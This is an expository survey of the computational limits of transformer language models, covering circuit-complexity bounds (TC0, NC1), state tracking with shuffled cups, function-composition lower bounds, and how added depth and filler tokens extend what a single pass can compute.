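# Computational limits on reasoning in transformer language models, in deduction, induction and abduction

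## Transformers and the three kinds of inference

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence, such as a sentence, and processes all of its positions at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Essentially every large language model in use today is a transformer that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and that writes by predicting repeatedly. People now use these models for work that needs reasoning, including research mathematics. How much reasoning the design permits is partly a mathematical question, because an ordinary transformer goes through the same fixed number of processing stages for each piece of text it produces, however hard the question is, and computer scientists can prove things about such a machine. The implications for real models are less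 clear, and depend on what training achieves, whether the model may write out intermediate steps, and what kind of reasoning the task requires.

### From a prompt to the next token

A program first cuts the prompt "Down by the river, the bank was" into tokens, the units that the model processes. Real systems usually keep common words whole and split rare ones into fragments, but in this example each word and the comma count as one token, for a total of eight. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, since otherwise it would have no record of word order. In the 2017 transformer, each vector held 512 numbers. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) compares this starting vector to a dictionary entry, because "bank" gets the same one whether the text is about rivers or money.

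The eight vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which has two parts. The first part is attention, which moves information between positions. At every position the layer multiplies the vector by three learned matrices and so gets three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it compares the query at "bank" with the key at each position up to and including "bank" itself, and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one:

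score(i, j) = (query at i · key at j) / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum of exp(score(i, m)) over all visible positions m

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The new information at position i is the sum of the values at all visible positions, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose, for illustration, that "river" scores 4 and the other six visible positions score 1 each. Then "river" gets a weight of about 0.77, so most of the new information at "bank" comes from "river", and the vector shifts towards the riverside sense of the word. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this computation in parallel with different matrices. The 2017 model had eight per layer.

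The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero and multiplies the result by another matrix. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there, so the position keeps the information it had.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, "was", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a selection procedure picks one, say "steep". Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that everything before this pick is deterministic, and that the pick is random only if the procedure samples from the probabilities. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, yielding one new token. The program then appends "steep" to the text and runs the model again, now on nine tokens.

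### Parallel inside a layer, serial between layers

Within a layer, the hardware can process all eight positions and all the heads in parallel, and longer text adds more of this parallel work. The layers must run in order because each one works on the output of the layer below. Suppose the model predicts "steep" by first settling what "bank" means, and the position at "was" then reads the result. This takes two layers, because every position in a layer reads the vectors that the layer below produced. The position at "was" might instead read "river" directly and skip the intermediate step. Much of the theory is about which problems have shortcuts like this.

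A model's depth is its number of layers, which its designers fix before training. The 2017 transformer had two stacks of six layers. Among recent openly available models, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 40 layers for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small, 80 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 88 for the 123-billion-parameter Mistral-Large. From the smallest of these to the largest, the number of parameters (learned weights) grows about fivefold, while the depth a little more than doubles.

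A layer is a rough unit for counting sequential steps, since it contains many small operations that must happen in order. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts elementary operations, each with at most two inputs, along the longest path from input to output. Adding up n numbers, for example, takes about log₂ n steps. When the text is as long as the model allows, the path has at most 11,662 steps for the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, which has 27 billion parameters, and at most 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model. These are upper bounds, because a different arrangement of operations might compute the same function in fewer steps. In the formula for the largest model, the length of the text, T, appears only as 20 · log₂ T, so doubling the text adds 20 steps, and there is no term for the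 difficulty of the question.

Older recurrent networks read one token after another and updated a running internal state, so the number of serial steps (steps that cannot start until an earlier one has finished) grew in proportion to the length of the text. This made them slow to train, because adding processors helps little when each step has to wait for the last. Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence for this reason, and in their comparison an attention layer needs a constant number of sequential operations where a recurrent layer needs one per token. This parallelism made training on very large amounts of text practical, and the transformer's fixed depth came with it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues more generally that most modern architectures suit parallel computation, but some problems are inherently serial.

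Another limit is that information moves only upwards through a transformer's layers, as *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) stresses. If the model settles the meaning of "bank" in its sixth layer, the first five layers cannot use that result when they process later words. In the paper's example, from 2025, a user tells Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred took the day off, got out his fishing pole and drove to the bank. When the user asked about footwear, the model gave advice for a river bank. When then asked whether this bank would have a cash machine, it replied that this was highly likely. The paper connects the mistake to earlier experiments on a small model, Gemma 2 9B, in which "bank" stayed ambiguous in the shallow layers and became a river bank only in the deep ones. It also concedes that newer models make this mistake much less often, so the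 example illustrates a mechanism but is weak evidence of how often it causes errors now.

In an ordinary transformer, the one route from the late layers back to the early ones is the text itself. Whatever the last layer contributes to the next token becomes part of the input, and the first layer can read it on the next pass. A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes and then reads back before it answers, and it makes use of this route. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer can put 80,000 layers of computation in sequence instead of 80, although everything that goes from the top of the stack back to the bottom has to fit through the choice of a token. (A looped transformer gets extra depth in another way, by running the same block of layers several times.)

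At first, users elicited chains of thought with prompts such as "let's think step by step". A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually through reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards good outcomes. Halverson counts this as the first big change since June 2024, when language models generally answered straight away. In July 2025 two reasoning models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model produced a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős had made in 1946, and nine mathematicians then verified it.

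### Deduction, induction and abduction

Philosophers usually divide reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the word "abduction", illustrated how the three are related with three statements about a bag of beans and a handful of beans. Any two of the statements can serve as premises for the third.

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
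|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Every bean in the bag is white. The handful came from the bag. | The handful is white. |
| Induction | The handful came from the bag. The handful is white. | Every bean in the bag is white. |
| Abduction | Every bean in the bag is white. The handful is white. | The handful came from the bag. |

Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Induction infers a general rule from particular cases, and abduction infers the hypothesis that would best explain an observation. Both can reach a false conclusion from true premises. If a handful of beans from a bag are all white, we might infer by induction that every bean in the bag is white, but there may be black beans at the bottom. If we know that every bean in a bag is white and find a handful of white beans nearby, we might infer by abduction that they came from that bag, but someone may have taken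 them from a different bag of white beans.

New information affects abduction and deduction differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), you know that Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row, and then you hear that somebody saw them jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they made up. Then you learn that they are former business partners with money matters to discuss, and the conclusion loses its support, though none of your earlier premises was false. A valid deduction, by contrast, stays valid whatever premises are added.

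Induction and abduction are harder to distinguish from each other than from deduction. According to the encyclopedia, an induction rests only on observed frequencies, while an abduction also appeals to what would explain them. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour might conclude that all elephants are grey from the count alone, which is induction, or because that would best explain the count, which is abduction. The philosopher Gilbert Harman went further and treated induction as a special type of abduction.

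"Abduction" has two meanings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* explains, Peirce used it to mean forming explanatory hypotheses, which people would then test by other means. In most modern writing, it means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Peirce tried to give his version a logical form: a surprising fact C turns up; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that this cannot be how anyone arrives at a new idea, since A already appears in the second premise. The modern version presupposes a list of candidates, and if the true explanation is missing from the list, people using it will choose what Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". Both meanings matter for testing a language model, because a multiple-choice test of explanations measures how well the model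 chooses but not whether it would have come up with the right candidate.

Scoring is also more complicated for inductive and abductive questions, because a model can reason as well as the evidence allows and still give a false answer. In deduction, a model that starts from true premises and gives a false answer has made a mistake somewhere.

### Three senses of "limited"

People who say a language model is limited may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

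The strongest claim is that no setting of the model's weights would solve the problem. A problem is expressible if some setting would solve it, whether or not anyone could find that setting. Results of this kind are theorems, so they hold for any model on any training data that meets their assumptions, such as a fixed depth and a single forward pass. A reasoning model that solves a problem after writing ten thousand tokens does not refute a theorem about one pass, because it has used many passes.

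A weaker claim is that suitable weights exist but training does not find them. A problem is learnable if training on a realistic amount of data leads to a solution in practice. The best-known result on what neural networks can represent is the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Halverson points out that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right weights. Mozer and colleagues make the same point about a proof on state tracking, which means correctly maintaining the current state of something through a sequence of updates. The proof shows that some state-tracking problems need only as many layers as the logarithm of the input's length, but it does not establish whether a model would learn the solution.

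Lastly, the claim may be only that a deployed system gets the task wrong in practice, with whatever written steps and tools its makers allow it. Mozer and colleagues give an example in which a user asked Gemini 3, in its "Thinking" mode, to pick a number from 1 to 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". The model chose 42 in its chain of thought and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. The user then guessed 42, and the model answered "lower" again. Checking whether two written numbers are equal is well within what a transformer can express, and according to the paper, the 42 was still in the text the model was reading. A lack of serial steps is therefore an unlikely explanation for this failure, though we can't tell from one transcript how often it occurs.

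Anwar, Saparov and colleagues first published the research agenda *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* in April 2024. It lists two questions about reasoning among the open problems for AI safety. The first is whether language models' weaknesses in reasoning are fundamental or would fade with better training or with scale (the size of a model together with its data and computation). They saw a risk either way, because a model that reasons poorly in unfamiliar situations may do harm by mistake, and good reasoning could help a model with bad aims do harm competently. The second question is how well models reason non-deductively, for instance whether they can infer rules from observations, since most studies until then had looked at deduction. The agenda predates reasoning models, and the failures it cites come mostly from studies published in 2022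 and 2023.

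## What a transformer can compute in one pass

Theorists need an exact model of the forward pass to prove that a transformer cannot solve a problem in one pass, and most use Boolean circuits. Like a stack of transformer layers, a circuit performs many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

### Circuits

A circuit takes a row of bits (0s and 1s) and sends them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a problem such as "are there more 1s than 0s?" requires a family of circuits, one for every input length n. Theorists study how size and depth grow with n.

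The three classes of problems that matter here are all defined by circuits of polynomial size, which means the size is at most some fixed power of the input length n.

| Class | Gates | Depth as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs to an AND or OR | Fixed |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Fixed |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs each | Proportional to log n |

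*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey of the theory by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes how NC1 contains TC0, which in turn contains AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 1984 proof that AC0 circuits cannot compute majority, so AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, although most complexity theorists believe it.

### From layers to circuits

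In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that anything a transformer can compute in one pass lies in TC0. Their main assumption is that every vector in the network takes up at most c · log₂ n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the input and c is a constant. Log₂ n bits are enough to specify a position in the input, which takes 16 bits for 65,536 tokens.

The proof begins with lookup tables. A function of k bits has 2^k possible inputs, so a table with 2^k rows can represent it. The table converts into a circuit of depth 3, with NOT gates first, then one AND gate per row, then one OR gate per output bit. If k is c · log₂ n, the table has n^c rows, which is polynomial in n. For example, with 1,024 tokens and c = 2, the function has 20 input bits and the table has 1,048,576 rows, or n². Anything that a transformer does to one or two vectors at a time therefore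 fits into a circuit of depth 3, however complicated the function is. This includes comparing a query with a key and applying the whole feed-forward network.

Lookup tables do not work for the sum in attention because it combines the values at all n positions. A table would need a row for every possible text, and the number of texts grows exponentially with n. With majority gates, a circuit of some fixed depth s can add n short numbers. AND, OR and NOT gates alone are not enough. For example, suppose each position holds a 1 or a 0 and an attention head gives every position the same weight. The head's output is then the fraction of 1s, and checking whether this exceeds one half is the same as computing majority.

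One layer now needs five small circuits in a row:

1. The scores for all pairs of positions, in parallel: depth 3.
2. The sum of the scores at each position, by which attention divides: depth s.
3. Each value multiplied by its weight: depth 3.
4. The sum of the weighted values: depth s.
5. The feed-forward network and everything else that happens at a single position: depth 3.

Each layer therefore adds 9 + 2s to the circuit's depth. Looking up the starting vectors adds 3, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)L. For an 80-layer model, this is 723 + 160s. The formula does not depend on the length of the text, so a longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper. If each position takes input only from earlier ones, as in models that generate text, the circuit just leaves out the wires from later positions.

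So far the proof allows an unrelated circuit for each input length n. Such a family of circuits could solve even some uncomputable problems, with the answer for each length wired in. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore showed that a single program, using only about log n bits of memory, can print the right circuit for any n. A family with this property is called uniform and can fairly be compared with ordinary algorithms.

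A polynomial size can still be very large. At 16 bits per number, one of the 2017 transformer's 512-number vectors takes up 8,192 bits, so for a text of n = 65,536 tokens the lookup table would have n^512 rows. A construction built from the individual multiplications would be far smaller, but the proof does not need one because its conclusion concerns depth.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that parallelism itself causes the limit, and that any architecture as easy to parallelise as the transformer will have a similar one. They call this idea speculative. They also mention that restricting the set of computations may make learning easier, but say they have no evidence for this.

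### Precision and the type of attention

The result changes if the assumptions do. Theorists study two simplified versions of attention alongside the usual one, which they call softmax attention. Unique hard attention puts all the weight on a single position with the highest score. Average hard attention divides the weight equally among the positions that tie for the highest score. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known upper bounds for one pass:

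| Attention | Bits per number | One pass lies in |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any number | AC0 |
| Average hard or softmax | Constant | AC0 |
| Average hard or softmax | Proportional to log n | TC0 |

Unique hard attention stays in AC0 because it copies one value instead of averaging, so the circuit needs no majority gates. With constant precision the model does average, but rounding limits how high it can count. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a toy number format that has no 9, so 9 is rounded to 8. A running sum of ones in this format stops at 8, which means that eight ones and eight hundred ones have the same sum. Every fixed format has a similar cap, though a much higher one. The transformers in the paper, which have no information about word order, can therefore check that a text contains exactly five a's, but not whether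 it has more a's than b's.

Real models use a fixed number of bits, so strictly speaking the AC0 bound applies to them. But log₂ of 65,536 is only 16, and 18 bits are enough to number the positions in a context window (the longest text a model accepts) of 256,000 tokens, so logarithmic precision seems a reasonable assumption at the lengths people use. There are also proofs that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, but in those proofs the model writes out intermediate steps.

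The last two bounds in the table are nearly exact. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the vectors can grow with the length of the text, transformers with constant precision can express everything in AC0, and transformers with logarithmic precision can express everything in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a single transformer that can evaluate any TC0 circuit written out in its prompt, which amounts to following instructions perfectly when they can be written as a shallow circuit.

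Adding two numbers of any length is in AC0, even though the school method carries from right to left, one column after another. A carry reaches a given column exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on. A circuit can test every candidate column at once with AND gates and combine the answers with an OR. Yuan and colleagues name multi-digit addition as something that fixed-depth transformers cannot compute, which is wrong as a claim about what they can express. If a model gets long sums wrong, a likelier explanation than limited depth is that training did not find the method.

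### Five cups

Tracking shuffled cups also looks serial, but nobody has found a fixed-depth shortcut for it. For example, five cups stand in a row with a ball under the cup at position 1. Someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 3 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 1 and 5. The ball's positions after each of the eight swaps are 2, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2, 4 and 4.

With two cups, a TC0 circuit can find the ball without tracking it through each swap, because it can count the swaps, and the ball is back where it started if the number is even. With five cups, counting is not enough because the order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts in position 1, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 5 moves it to position 5, while making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 2.

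There is a partial shortcut, which is to merge neighbouring swaps in parallel. Each row below gives the final position of a cup that starts at position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 before that block of swaps:

| Swaps | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 and 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 and 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
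| 1 to 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 to 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 to 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The first round of merging produces the first four rows, the second produces the next two, and the third produces the last. Every row has to cover all five starting positions because the ball's position before swap 5 is not yet known when swaps 5 and 6 are merged. Eight swaps take three rounds, and 1,024 swaps take ten. Each merge is a small circuit of fixed size, so the total depth grows like log n for n swaps, which puts the problem in NC1.

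Could a cleverer circuit do it in fixed depth? David Barrington proved in 1989 that any NC1 problem can be rewritten as a list of shuffles of five objects. The core of the proof is a way of computing AND with cups. Let shuffle A move the cups at positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to positions 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and let shuffle B move them to 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. Given two bits x and y, do A if x is 1, then B if y is 1, then undo A if x is 1, then undo B if y is 1. A ball that starts at position 1 moves as follows:

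| x | y | After A | After B | After undoing A | After undoing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The ball ends up at position 3 if both bits are 1, and otherwise returns to position 1. When both bits are 1, the combined shuffle is a single cycle through all five cups, like A and B, so after some renumbering it can replace A or B in a larger AND. NOT takes one extra fixed shuffle, and OR can be built from AND and NOT. Each level of gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a list of at most 4^(log₂ n) = n² shuffles, each made of a few swaps. With four or fewer cups, the construction fails because the shuffles cancel out after a few levels of nesting, and TC0 circuits are known for those cases.

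If some TC0 circuit could track five cups through any list of swaps, one could solve any NC1 problem in fixed depth by rewriting it as such a list, running the circuit and reading off the answer. TC0 would then equal NC1. Most theorists believe the two classes are different, and if they are, no transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily long lists in a single pass.

Many other problems can be converted into this one, so *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses it as a model for state tracking in general. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) encodes shuffles of five objects as sequences of chess moves, which shows that following a chess game is just as hard as tracking the shuffles when the record gives only each move's starting and ending squares. The difficulty can depend on how the task is presented. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*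 (2026) notes that cups that look different are often easier to track in a video, because a model can recognise the right cup at the end and ignore the shuffling.

### Connected towns, and what rests on conjecture

Another standard example is graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a list of two-way roads between pairs of towns contains a route from one particular town to another. This problem is complete for LOGSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with about log n bits of working memory. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and every other problem in the class converts into it. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that, because TC0 lies inside LOGSPACE, nothing a transformer computes in one pass is harder than connectivity, and that if the two classes differ, a transformer cannot solve connectivity in one pass for large enough maps.

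If TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, a transformer cannot solve several further problems in one pass. These include solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a grammar generates a given string. The most relevant to deduction is Horn-clause satisfiability, which asks whether a set of facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C" can all be true together. The natural method is to apply the rules repeatedly, using each new conclusion in the next step.

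All of these impossibility results depend on unproven conjectures. No one has ruled out that TC0 equals NC1, LOGSPACE or even P, and if it equals P, depth alone would not put any of these problems out of reach. Because NC1 lies inside LOGSPACE and LOGSPACE inside P, the cup result needs the strongest assumption and the Horn-clause result the weakest.

The one exception is the permanent of a grid of numbers, which is the sum of the products from all the ways of choosing one entry in each row and column. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent is not in the most strictly uniform version of TC0, and Yuan and colleagues report that this version contains what transformers compute in one pass. Together, these results show, without relying on any conjecture, that transformers cannot compute the permanent in one pass. But theorists believe the permanent is far harder than any of the problems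 above, so we can conclude little from this about ordinary reasoning.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) explains why stronger limits on transformers are hard to prove. The best lower bounds for TC0 circuits show only that some problems need slightly more than n wires, whereas simulating a single attention layer already takes about n² wires. A lower bound strong enough to carry over to transformers would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

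### A limit that needs no conjecture

Chen and colleagues got round this by counting how much information attention can move, and by making use of the fact that each position in a text-generating transformer (a decoder) sees only what comes before it. Their task is function composition, where the output of one table is part of the input to the next. Here is a small case with three tables, in the order in which they appear in the prompt:

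| Part of the prompt | Contents |
|---|---|
| Table 3: hour and room → speaker | 9, Blue → Kim; 9, Red → Lee; 10, Blue → Roy; 10, Red → Sam |
| Table 2: day and team → room | Monday, X → Blue; Monday, Y → Red; Tuesday, X → Red; Tuesday, Y → Blue |
| Table 1: person → team | Ann → Y; Bob → X |
| Starting value | Ann |
| Query | Tuesday, 10 |

Ann is in team Y, team Y is in the Blue room on Tuesday, and Roy is the speaker in the Blue room at 10. The table used last appears first in the prompt, and in the general version it is also the longest.

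Call the number of layers L, the number of attention heads per layer H, the length of each head's vectors d, the number of bits per number p, and the number of tokens in the prompt n. The theorem is that an L-layer decoder cannot solve every case of this task with L tables if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

The proof does not rely on any conjecture. One more layer is enough to make the task easy. A transformer with L + 1 layers and one head per layer can do it, and the size of its vectors needs to grow only as a power of log n. At the last position, the first layer finds the starting value, and each later layer looks up a value in one table.

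The proof treats the computation as communication between players, each holding one part of the prompt. The player with the query must give the answer, and each layer is one round of messages. Each attention head collects a weighted sum and a total weight from a table. For the query's single token, all the heads together collect at most 2 × H × d × p bits per round, however long the table is. No information passes back to Table 3, because its positions cannot attend to later text.

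In the first round, the query player has "Tuesday, 10" but not yet "Ann", so it must collect information from Table 1 without knowing the name. If Table 1 is long enough, it has more possible versions than there are possible messages, so a large group of versions must all produce the same message. The query player cannot tell these versions apart, so its request to Table 2 in the second round is the same for all of them. A large group of versions of Table 2 will also look alike, and the same happens with each table in turn. After L rounds, two versions of the last table have still produced identical messages but require different answers. The model gives the same answer to both, so one of its answers is wrong.

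The query has several parts to block a shortcut. Without the hour, the model could use Table 3 to find the speaker for each room in Table 2 and store it at that row in advance. In the small example, it could still store both speakers at each row, one for each hour, but in the theorem there are far too many possible hours to store a speaker for every one.

Chen and colleagues let the feed-forward networks compute any function between rounds, so the theorem concerns only how information moves. The theorem also depends on the direction of reading. In an encoder, where every position can attend to the whole text, about 2 log₂ L + 1 layers are enough, because each table entry can attend to the query and the model can merge lookups in pairs, much as in the cups example.

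### How long a prompt the theorem needs

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, turned the inequality round to find the shortest prompt at which it guarantees failure. Since 2^(4L) is 16^L, the condition is the same as n ≥ (H × d × p)^(16^L). The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an openly available model, has 28 layers, 28 heads per layer, head vectors of length 128 and 16-bit numbers:

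H × d × p = 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344 ≈ 10^4.76

16^28 = 2^112 ≈ 5.19 × 10^33

n ≥ 10^(4.76 × 5.19 × 10^33) ≈ 10^(2.47 × 10^34)

This agrees with the paper's figure of about 10^(10^34.4) tokens, a number with more than 10^34 digits. For the 64-layer, 32-billion-parameter version, Kurtulush gets 10^(10^77.8). Depth only partly explains why these numbers are so large. Even if the smaller model had just one layer, the theorem would apply only from 57,344^16 tokens, or about 10^76.

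So the theorem implies nothing about any real model at any real prompt length, and Kurtulush treats it only as the motivation for a set of experiments. Real models may still be unable to do the task, because the threshold comes from the bookkeeping in the proof and may be much higher than the point where composition becomes impossible. The construction with one extra layer is more informative at ordinary lengths. It shows that 28 layers can express a chain of 27 lookups if the vectors are long enough, though training may not find the weights.

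The TC0 results do not give an input length at which a transformer must fail. They describe what happens as the input length n grows without limit, but a context window is finite. For any fixed input length, even a depth-3 circuit can solve every problem if it is large enough to hold the complete table of answers. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their results do not rule out a transformer solving these problems easily when n is small. The results also concern solving every case correctly, so they are compatible with a model that tracks most lists of swaps correctly and fails on a few.

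If the conjectures hold, no single set of weights can track five cups through lists of swaps of every length in one pass. More training data or longer vectors would not change this, as long as the number of layers stays the same. Merrill and Sabharwal propose using transformers to test the conjectures. If a trained model solved a problem like this perfectly on harder instances than any in its training, that would be some evidence that the problem is in TC0 after all. The evidence would be weak for cups, because merging a million swaps in pairs takes only 20 rounds, and a model with a few dozen layers might manage that without any shortcut.

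## How added depth, loops and filler tokens extend one pass

The limits on a single pass apply to transformers with a fixed number of layers as the input grows without bound. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed that, for an input of length n, a number of layers proportional to log n is enough to recognise regular languages and solve graph connectivity, two problems that probably lie outside TC0.

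### Merging in pairs

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. Cup tracking is an example, with the 120 possible arrangements of five cups as the states and each swap as a symbol. Each symbol can be represented by a table that gives the next state for each current state. Two neighbouring tables combine into one table of the same size, and the grouping doesn't matter as long as the order stays the same. Pairwise merging therefore works for any regular language, as it does for the cups, and combines the tables for n symbols in about log₂ n rounds.

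Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can do this with four layers per round and five more besides:

layers = 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Eight swaps need 17 layers and 1,024 swaps need 45, so doubling the input adds four layers. A looped version, which reuses one set of weights for inputs of every length, needs eight layers per round and nine at the end. Its extra layers compute which positions take part in the current round, information that a transformer with separate layers can have built into its weights.

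For connectivity, the transformer repeatedly doubles the length of the routes it can detect. It starts with a table of which pairs of towns have a direct road. Towns i and j are at most two roads apart if some town k has a direct road to both. Applying the same test to the new table finds all routes of up to four roads, and a third round finds those of up to eight. Each round takes two layers. The first checks every combination of i, k and j, and the second checks whether any k worked for a given i and j. Including the layers for setting up and reading off the answer, n towns require 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers.

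One can also turn these formulas round to find the largest input that a given model has enough layers for. Merrill and Sabharwal give figures for 32 and 80 layers, the depths of a small and a large Llama 3.1 model. Their strings figures are slightly too high for their own construction:

| Problem | Layers | Figure in the paper | Largest input by the exact layer formula | By the simplified formula in the paper |
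|---|---|---|---|---|
| String length | 32 | 107 | 64 | 54 |
| String length | 80 | 440,000 | 262,144 | About 220,000 |
| Towns | 32 | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| Towns | 80 | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion | 1.07 billion |

For a model with d layers, the simplified formulas are 2^((d−9)/4) + 1 for strings and 2^((d−20)/2) for towns. Both leave a margin for rounding, but the figures 107 and 440,000 come from 2^((d−5)/4), which ignores it. A string of 107 symbols needs seven rounds, or 33 layers, one more than the model has. This error doesn't affect the theorem. All of these are lengths at which a solution certainly exists, so a cleverer construction might handle longer inputs.

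The figure of 2.1 billion towns is more misleading, because the construction needs a prompt with n² tokens for the map and another n³ blank tokens as working space. That is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 towns and around 10^28 for 2.1 billion. A context window of a million tokens has room for only 99 towns, for which 32 layers are enough, so context length limits this method long before depth does. The construction also needs some attention heads that can attend to later positions, which text-generating models don't have.

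Under a widely believed conjecture, logarithmic depth isn't enough to express Horn-clause satisfiability, a problem involving facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C". Roughly speaking, the difficulty is that merging rules with two premises can produce longer rules. "If A, then B" and "if B, then C" combine into "if A, then C", which is no longer than the originals, so chains of one-premise rules are the road problem again. But "if A and B, then C" and "if C and D, then E" combine into "if A, B and D, then E", which has three premises, and further merging can add more.

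### Wider instead of deeper

Designers can also widen a model by giving it longer vectors, but Merrill and Sabharwal show that this does little for serial problems. If depth stays fixed and width grows as any fixed power of n, the transformer remains inside TC0. Assuming TC0 is smaller than NC1, width would have to grow faster than any polynomial to solve the five-cup problem at every length.

They then tested whether training finds what the theory allows. The task was to combine a sequence of even permutations of five objects (those that an even number of swaps can produce), and the training data gave the right running result after every permutation. They trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations. For each model they recorded the furthest position at which it was still right at least 95% of the time, and they kept the best of several training runs.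 In one series they varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers with vectors of length 512. In the other they kept 6 layers and varied the vector length from 128 to 1,024. The results lie close to two lines:

depth = 4.8 · log₂(length reached) − 15.8

length reached = 7.2 · log₂(width) − 41.7

According to the first line, adding about five layers doubles the number of permutations a model can handle, and a 24-layer model can handle roughly 310. According to the second, doubling the width adds only about seven permutations, which takes a 6-layer model from 23 to 30. If that line continued, a 6-layer model would need vectors with hundreds of trillions of numbers to handle 310.

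The trained models came close to what theory says is expressible. The theoretical construction adds four layers each time the number of permutations doubles, while the trained models needed 4.8. For 310 permutations, the construction needs 41 layers. The trained models needed fewer, but they only had to be right 95% of the time. The experiment also used favourable conditions, since the models got feedback after every step and were tested on lengths within the range of the training data. We therefore cannot tell whether any model learned a method that works beyond that range.

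Filler tokens are another way to add width. A filler or pause token is a symbol such as "..." that carries no information about the question but gives the model an extra position to compute at. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that with a number of filler tokens polynomial in n, a transformer of fixed depth can express everything in AC0 with constant precision and everything in TC0 with logarithmic precision. These are the most that fixed depth allows at each precision.

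In the proof, each gate and each wire of a circuit gets its own filler token. Two transformer layers simulate one layer of gates. The first copies each gate's inputs to the tokens for its wires, and the second combines them at the token for the gate. Without filler tokens, a constant-precision transformer with short vectors has too few positions for some of the larger circuits in AC0. The extra positions run in parallel and add no serial steps, because the filler tokens don't depend on the model's output and so carry nothing from the last layer back to the first. London and Kanade also proved, for constant precision, that for every depth there is a greater depth at which a transformer can do things it couldn't do at the original depth with any polynomial number of filler tokens.

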